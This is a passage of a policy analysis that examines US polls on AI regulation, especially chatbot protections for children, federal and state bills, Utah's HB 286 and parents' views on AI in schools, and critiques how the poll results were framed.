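The statement on lawsuits specified that the company's product had contributed to the harm. In real cases the two sides often dispute this, as the conflicting accounts of chatbots' role in teenagers' suicides suggest. People who agree that a company should answer for harm it helped to cause may still disagree about how much proof a family should need, or whether a company that took reasonable precautions should pay. The statement also did not mention possible side effects, such as companies banning teenagers to avoid lawsuits.

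The duty of loyalty has a similar gap. Most people like the idea of a company acting in its users' best interests, but respondents who agree with that principle could still disagree about whether it requires a chatbot to end a long conversation that an adult wants to continue. The comparison with doctors and lawyers makes the duty sound familiar, but a lawyer knows the client, while an AI company would have to decide what is good for each of its millions of users.

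### What the public does agree on

The YouGov survey, which used a more balanced format, also found a consensus on sexual content. It asked whether AI tools "should be allowed" or "should not be allowed" to do various things, and 92% said they should not be allowed to generate sexually explicit content of children, while 2% said they should. On self-harm, 86% were against letting AI tools encourage it or give instructions for it. Each respondent saw 10 of the 15 items, so about 720 people judged each one, which is enough for results this lopsided.

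YouGov asked about sexual content depicting children, while IFS asked about sexual conversations with children. Among people who took a side, about 98% were opposed in the YouGov survey, compared with 91% in the IFS poll, even though IFS used a more leading format. The 9% who disagreed with IFS's ban may include some people who misread the question, were not paying attention, or dislike bans in general.

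The National Review article also cites a broader Gallup question from September 2025, in which 80% of Americans prioritized AI safety even if it slowed innovation. That result was only 10 points lower than on the IFS priority question, even though Gallup's question mentioned a tradeoff.

Opinion is more divided on children's ordinary use of chatbots, which several of the bills in Congress would restrict. In an April 2026 survey, 55% of Americans thought it was a bad idea for parents to let their children use AI tools, and 16% thought it was a good one. According to YouGov's analysis, parents of children under 18 were less negative, with 42% calling it a bad idea and 30% a good one. Fathers split 42% to 37%, and mothers 43% to 24%. A third of parents had used AI to help with homework.

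In *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 that began in late September 2025. They found that 64% already used chatbots, though only about half of parents said their teenager did. Of the teenagers surveyed, 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support or advice. A law aimed at chatbots used for emotional support could therefore affect many more children if its definitions were loose.

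### From "mandate" to legislation

Toscano and Hayden wrote in Deseret News, "Republicans have a mandate, if they want it." The poll supports a mandate to stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, but it gives much weaker support to any particular bill because its questions did not cover age checks, parental consent or keeping minors off companion chatbots.

Toscano told National Review that IFS polls on many issues and that he could not recall a result "so tilted in one direction." He meant this as a sign of how strongly people felt. One would also expect such a result from questions that few people could comfortably answer the other way.

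No member of Congress is known to have cited the poll in a hearing. Hawley's hearing and the CHAT Act both came before IFS published the poll, so it cannot have prompted them, and there is no evidence that it shaped the bills that followed.

Hawley's GUARD Act is the bill closest to IFS's concerns. It would ban AI companions for minors and require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encouraged them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, as Senator Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce it, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. This differs from the private right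 to sue that 90% supported in the poll.

Critics object mainly to the parts of the bill that IFS did not ask about. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the definition of a companion is so vague that teenagers could lose access to homework help and customer service. It also objects that parents could not consent on a child's behalf and that users could not appeal a mistaken age check. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that some companions could serve minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. Hawley calls the bill "targeted" and "tailored." A new poll would probably be most useful on whether parents should be able to overrule the ban, given how divided they are.

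Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, has a bill that leaves more to parents. His CHATBOT Act would require their consent before a minor could open an account and let them supervise the child's use through a family account. If a child on such an account seemed suicidal, the company would have to notify the parent. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on August 5, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). The committee also approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would prohibit advertising to minors through chatbots, and the Kids Online Safety Act, which would impose a "duty of care" on online platforms.

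Even that duty, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, has been hard to pass. It demands less than the duty of loyalty, which would require platforms to act in each user's best interests. The House left it out of its own package, the KIDS Act, which passed 267 to 117 on June 29. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the package includes parental controls for chatbots and lets states keep stricter laws. Marsha Blackburn and other senators opposed the package as too weak. If 90% of the public wants a duty of loyalty, Congress has shown little sign of responding.

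Husted's CHAT Act was not among the bills the Commerce Committee approved. A week before the vote, Husted and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a new bill to prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The GUARD Act was still waiting for a Senate vote in late June, and there is no report of one since. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

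States have been more active, with legislators in 37 of them introducing about 126 bills on chatbots in 2026, by the count in the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). They also face less risk of federal preemption on chatbots than on AI in general. The Trump administration still seeks preemption but asked Congress to spare state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026).

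## The December 2025 voter survey and the polls that followed

In December 2025, just after the fight over the defense bill, IFS asked almost 6,200 voters what AI laws they favored and whether a candidate's position on AI would affect their vote. IFS concluded that "accelerationism," its label for the view that companies should build AI as fast as possible with few legal limits, would probably hurt the politicians who backed it.

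A company other than YouGov fielded this survey. Toscano and Stone, who published the results in January 2026, do not name the company or explain how it recruited and weighted respondents. The sample was national, with extra interviews in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan so that IFS could report on each state separately. IFS classified Michigan as purple and the other five as red.

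### Attitudes to AI

IFS repeated its 2024 question about AI and society. Of the respondents, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". IFS combines the first two groups to report that 71% have a negative view. That total covers a wide range of opinion, since someone who chose "concerning" may still find AI useful.

Toscano and Stone also write that concern is "growing rapidly." Their only earlier figure is the 55% from 2024, which came from adults under 40, and they warn in a footnote against making too much of the comparison. The Pew Research Center has better evidence on the trend, because it repeats the same question and recruits its panel by randomly sampling addresses. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, report that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025,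 up from 37% in 2021. Among Republicans, though, the share had fallen 9 points since 2023.

IFS then showed voters five quotations about AI in random order, without naming their authors. The Washington Stand's *As AI 'Nudify' Apps Proliferate, Polls Show Strong Majority of U.S. Voters* (2026) gives two of the figures for how many voters disagreed.

| Source of the quotation | Main point | Agreed | Disagreed |
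|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders should use moral discernment | 60% | 8% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against the working man | 44% | 18% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% | 18% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Cut red tape so that American companies win | 35% | 21% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% | 31% |

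Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are skeptical of accelerationism. Voters were less keen on it than on the pope's advice, but more agreed than disagreed with each of the three pro-AI quotations, including the one from Sacks about red tape. The pope's lead is also weak evidence of voters' views on regulation, because he asks developers to behave well and does not mention laws.

Sixty-three percent of voters opposed children's use of AI companions, including some who would allow exceptions. Another 30% thought AI friends were all right for children if they did not replace human ones, and 7% saw them as a solution to childhood loneliness. IFS calls this "overwhelming support for blocking and restricting access." But 37% accepted AI companions for children in some form, and if the 23% who would allow exceptions are a share of all voters, only 40% opposed them without exception. In September,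 by comparison, about nine in ten people wanted to prohibit chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors.

Asked to pick their worries about their children's future from a list, 38% of parents with children at home chose AI's effect on job prospects, the same share as chose the country's political direction. More parents chose health (51%), crime (50%), the quality of education (47%), mental health (42%) and technology changing childhood (39%). Toscano and Stone argue that AI is still among parents' top concerns, since the list mentioned it only in connection with work. They may be right, but the survey did not ask parents about AI more broadly.

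Voters were calmer about their own jobs than the Institute for Family Studies suggests. Its survey summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, refers to "an intense sense of precarity" because 51% of workers were at least a little worried that AI would replace them within two years. Nearly half of them were only "a little worried." Another 47% of workers were not worried at all, and 2% believed they had already lost a job to AI.

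### Penalties for AI companies

About 80% of likely midterm voters wanted Congress to hold AI companies legally liable for harm to children, and 76% supported requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. A smaller majority, 62%, thought states should be free to regulate how businesses and households use AI.

IFS also described five kinds of harm and asked whether the company responsible should face "major financial fines or penalties." Support was 70% if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was lower for a major error in a legal case (58%) and wrong answers given to a student (43%).

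Toscano and Stone present these results as confirming the September poll, and the results do confirm that most voters want penalties. But support dropped from 90% for families' right to sue in September to 80% for liability and 70% for the suicide scenario. IFS changed the wording, the sample and the pollster at the same time, and any of these changes may explain the drop.

### The candidate experiment

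To test whether AI could affect elections, IFS ran an experiment inside the survey. It had three steps:

1. Each respondent read about a candidate for Congress in their district in 2026, either a Democrat or a Republican. The survey company chose the party at random.
2. It also gave the candidate one of three positions at random: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centers.
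3. The respondent said whether this position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

IFS then subtracted the share who were less likely to support a candidate from the share who were more likely. If 40% of a group were more likely and 25% less likely, the score would be +15.

The survey assigned candidates to respondents at random, so the people who read about liability should closely resemble those who read about preemption. A gap between their scores therefore reflects the difference in positions, which is an advantage over asking voters whether AI matters to them. But IFS describes no comparison group that read about a candidate with no position on AI. A Harris voter might say they are "less likely" to vote for any Republican, so a score below zero does not prove that the position reduced the candidate's support.

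IFS compared "Republican-aligned" voters, meaning Trump voters and conservatives who had not voted in 2024, with "Democratic-aligned" voters, defined the same way. Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates with both groups. Democratic-aligned voters opposed candidates who supported preemption or faster permits for power plants.

Republican-aligned voters were about neutral on preemption nationally, but their views varied by state. Supporting it hurt Republican candidates with these voters in the 17 states where Trump did best, and helped in Washington, D.C., and the 16 states where he did worst. It did not hurt candidates in the purple states as a group, although Republican-aligned voters in Michigan were among the most hostile to preemption. A candidate's support for faster power plant permits made little difference to Republican-aligned voters nationally, and had at most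 "extremely modest negative effects" in red states.

These findings do not support the brief's strongest claim, that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials." A Republican running in a blue-state primary would apparently gain from supporting preemption. IFS also tested only two pro-AI positions. For example, it did not test support for a candidate who wanted more AI in medical research, even though Altman's quotation about science was the most popular of the pro-AI statements.

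The summary article warns that Trump voters in red states "will oppose Republican candidates at the ballot box" if those candidates push policies to accelerate AI. In the brief, however, Toscano and Stone advise taking voters' reports about changing their vote "with a grain of salt."

The split between red and blue states may also be less reliable than it looks. The results are divided into 36 cells (six combinations of party and position, two groups of voters and three groups of states), with about 170 people in each if respondents were evenly spread. If 30% of a cell were more likely to support a candidate and 30% less likely, the margin of error on the score would be about 12 points either way, before allowing for weighting. Blue-state cells were probably smaller, because none of the extra interviews took place in those states.

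Even an exact score would be a poor forecast of votes. IFS asked people to react to one issue, whereas a real voter also knows the candidate's party, record and other views. Many people who answer "less likely" dislike the policy but will vote for their party anyway, and others would never have voted for the candidate. IFS also did not ask anyone to choose between two candidates, as voters do in an election.

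### Utah and the fight over HB 286

Within weeks, IFS was using the survey in a dispute between the White House and Republicans in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). The bill would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish plans for public safety and child protection, along with summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. A House committee approved it unanimously.

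On February 12, 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable." The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, 2026), gives no reason beyond the administration's "AI Agenda." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the memo a sign that the administration was starting to intervene directly in the states.

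IFS responded the following week with its *Utah Poll* (2026), which drew on more than 500 Utah voters from the December survey. The poll reported that 63% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats in the state supported states' right to regulate AI. Utah voters also disliked Andreessen's quotation more than voters nationally did, with 23% agreeing and about 40% disagreeing. They split almost evenly on Sacks's, by 30% to 29%.

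IFS argued that HB 286 "will be popular with voters," but its own questions had not asked about the bill. They covered fines for harm that had already happened, while the bill's main provisions concerned plans and disclosure. A voter could easily support the fines and doubt those provisions. IFS also cited a Public Opinion Strategies poll in which 90% supported HB 286, but it did not give the question's wording. The bill's sponsor used the same figure in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

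The Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank in Utah, reached a different conclusion from its own survey with the pollster Y2 Analytics. Derek Monson, its executive director, writes in Utah Policy's *Guest opinion* that Utah voters see AI as a helpful tool, particularly in science, health care and business, but are more skeptical about its use in policing, education and family life. They consider parents primarily responsible for children's safety with AI and rank state and federal government low. Monson concludes that lawmakers should avoid "the blunt instrument of law" and leave families, schools and companies room to act.

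The two surveys do not really conflict, because a parent can feel primarily responsible for a child's safety and still want the state to fine a company that endangers the child. Monson acknowledges that Utah voters generally support some regulation of AI in many areas. The answers to Sutherland's question about responsibility are therefore weak evidence against a law like HB 286. Support for fines in the IFS survey is only indirect evidence that voters would favor such a law.

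Conservative media also disagreed with the White House on this issue. The Washington Stand, published by the Christian advocacy group Family Research Council, reported in January that red-state Republicans were less likely to support candidates who favored preemption. Like the IFS summary, it left out the neutral national result and the favorable one in blue states. A March 4 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), defended HB 286 as a measured bill that created no new agency and no private right to sue.

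The bill still failed when the session ended on March 6. The House majority leader, Casey Snider, had moved to set it aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). A separate bill on the safety of companion chatbots did pass the House, according to News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill*. In Florida, another of the six states surveyed, AI bills backed by Governor Ron DeSantis struggled in a Republican House whose speaker preferred to let federal regulators lead, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Republican legislators in both states evidently did not fear voters enough to defy the White House or their own leaders.

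### What other pollsters found among Republicans

Pollsters with no stake in the preemption fight agree with IFS that most Republican voters want AI regulated. The strongest evidence comes from a survey of 1,202 adults in summer 2025, described in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. It is the strongest because respondents read a briefing and then arguments for and against several proposals before answering, and experts from each side had reviewed the material.

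Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 84% of Republicans wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those used in hiring and health care, to pass a government test before use, and 82% favored government audits. The survey used opt-in online panels, like YouGov's, and covered federal rules rather than the states' power to make their own.

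Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*, from May 2026, shows why that distinction matters. Only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles. But 59% thought the federal government should set the rules, while 24% preferred to leave them to the states. Harris voters leaned the same way, by 51% to 27%. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025 Pew found 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats.

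IFS has good evidence that Trump voters want limits on AI companies. Its case that they would punish a Republican for supporting preemption is much weaker, since most of them would rather have federal rules. They may still object to blocking state laws before federal rules exist.

### The 2026 midterms

Toscano and Stone warned that politicians who ignored public opinion on AI might find themselves "unexpectedly thwarted at the ballot box." Republicans lost control of Congress in November 2026, but there is little sign that AI was the reason. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of voters named AI as the country's biggest issue and 2% named it second, while 45% put the cost of living in their top two.

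The issue of AI may have helped Democrats slightly. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that 64% of likely voters wanted the government to regulate AI, and that Democrats had a significant advantage on the issue. But Rasmussen also found Democrats 8 points ahead in the race for Congress and leading on national security, so their advantage on AI may just have reflected a good year for the party.

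A proper test of the IFS warning would compare Republicans who supported preemption with similar Republicans who opposed it, especially in red-state primaries, where IFS thought the danger was greatest. It would also have to account for spending, because political groups on both sides of the AI debate spent millions of dollars on candidates. No such comparison appears to have been published by early December 2026.

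### AI in schools

IFS went back to YouGov for its next large poll, which was again about children. In July 2026, YouGov asked 2,000 parents of school-age children whether they would support "such a policy to pause the introduction of AI into schools." IFS reported that 75% would support it and 25% would oppose it, with Republicans in favor by 3 to 1 and Democrats similarly supportive. The figures add up to 100%, so either parents could not answer "not sure" or IFS left those answers out.

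IFS released this result on September 9, a week after New York City banned AI in its classrooms through eighth grade and Los Angeles banned it in every grade. Terry (2026), in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools*, reported more of the poll's results in National Review in November. A smaller majority, 56%, wanted schools to block students' use of AI completely, and about another quarter wanted less of it than their schools had. Support for a pause may have been 19 points higher than for a complete block because a pause can end and applies to bringing AI into schools.

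*Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), from the advocacy group National Parents Union, seemed to find the opposite. The group's pollster, Echelon Insights, surveyed 1,528 parents of public school students on September 7–11, and 77% wanted schools to teach students to use AI tools effectively. Rubin's EdSurge article, *Survey*, likewise reported that parents wanted AI in the classroom if schools handled it responsibly.

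Yet in the same poll, 71% of parents supported banning students from using AI chatbots during the school day. Since 77% and 71% add up to 148%, at least 48% of parents supported both. The National Parents Union makes the same calculation and interprets it as showing that parents want supervised use. Those parents may instead want students to learn about AI from a teacher without using a chatbot at school, and the poll's questions do not distinguish between these views.

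| Poll | What parents responded to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EdChoice, June 2026 | AI in the classroom | 60% in favor |
| Institute for Family Studies, July 2026 | Pausing the introduction of AI into schools | 75% in favor |
| Same IFS poll | Blocking students' use of AI completely | 56% in favor |
| National Parents Union, September 2026 | Teaching students to use AI tools effectively | 77% in favor |
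| Same National Parents Union poll | Banning students' use of chatbots during the school day | 71% in favor |

The result hardest to reconcile with the IFS poll comes from EdChoice's *The Public, Parents, and K–12 Education* (2026), a Morning Consult survey for a group that promotes school choice. If 60% of parents support AI in the classroom, as EdChoice found, and 56% want students' use blocked completely, as IFS found, at least 16% must hold both views. They could do so because "AI in the classroom" could mean a teacher using it to plan lessons, while IFS asked about use by students. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may also have raised both figures.
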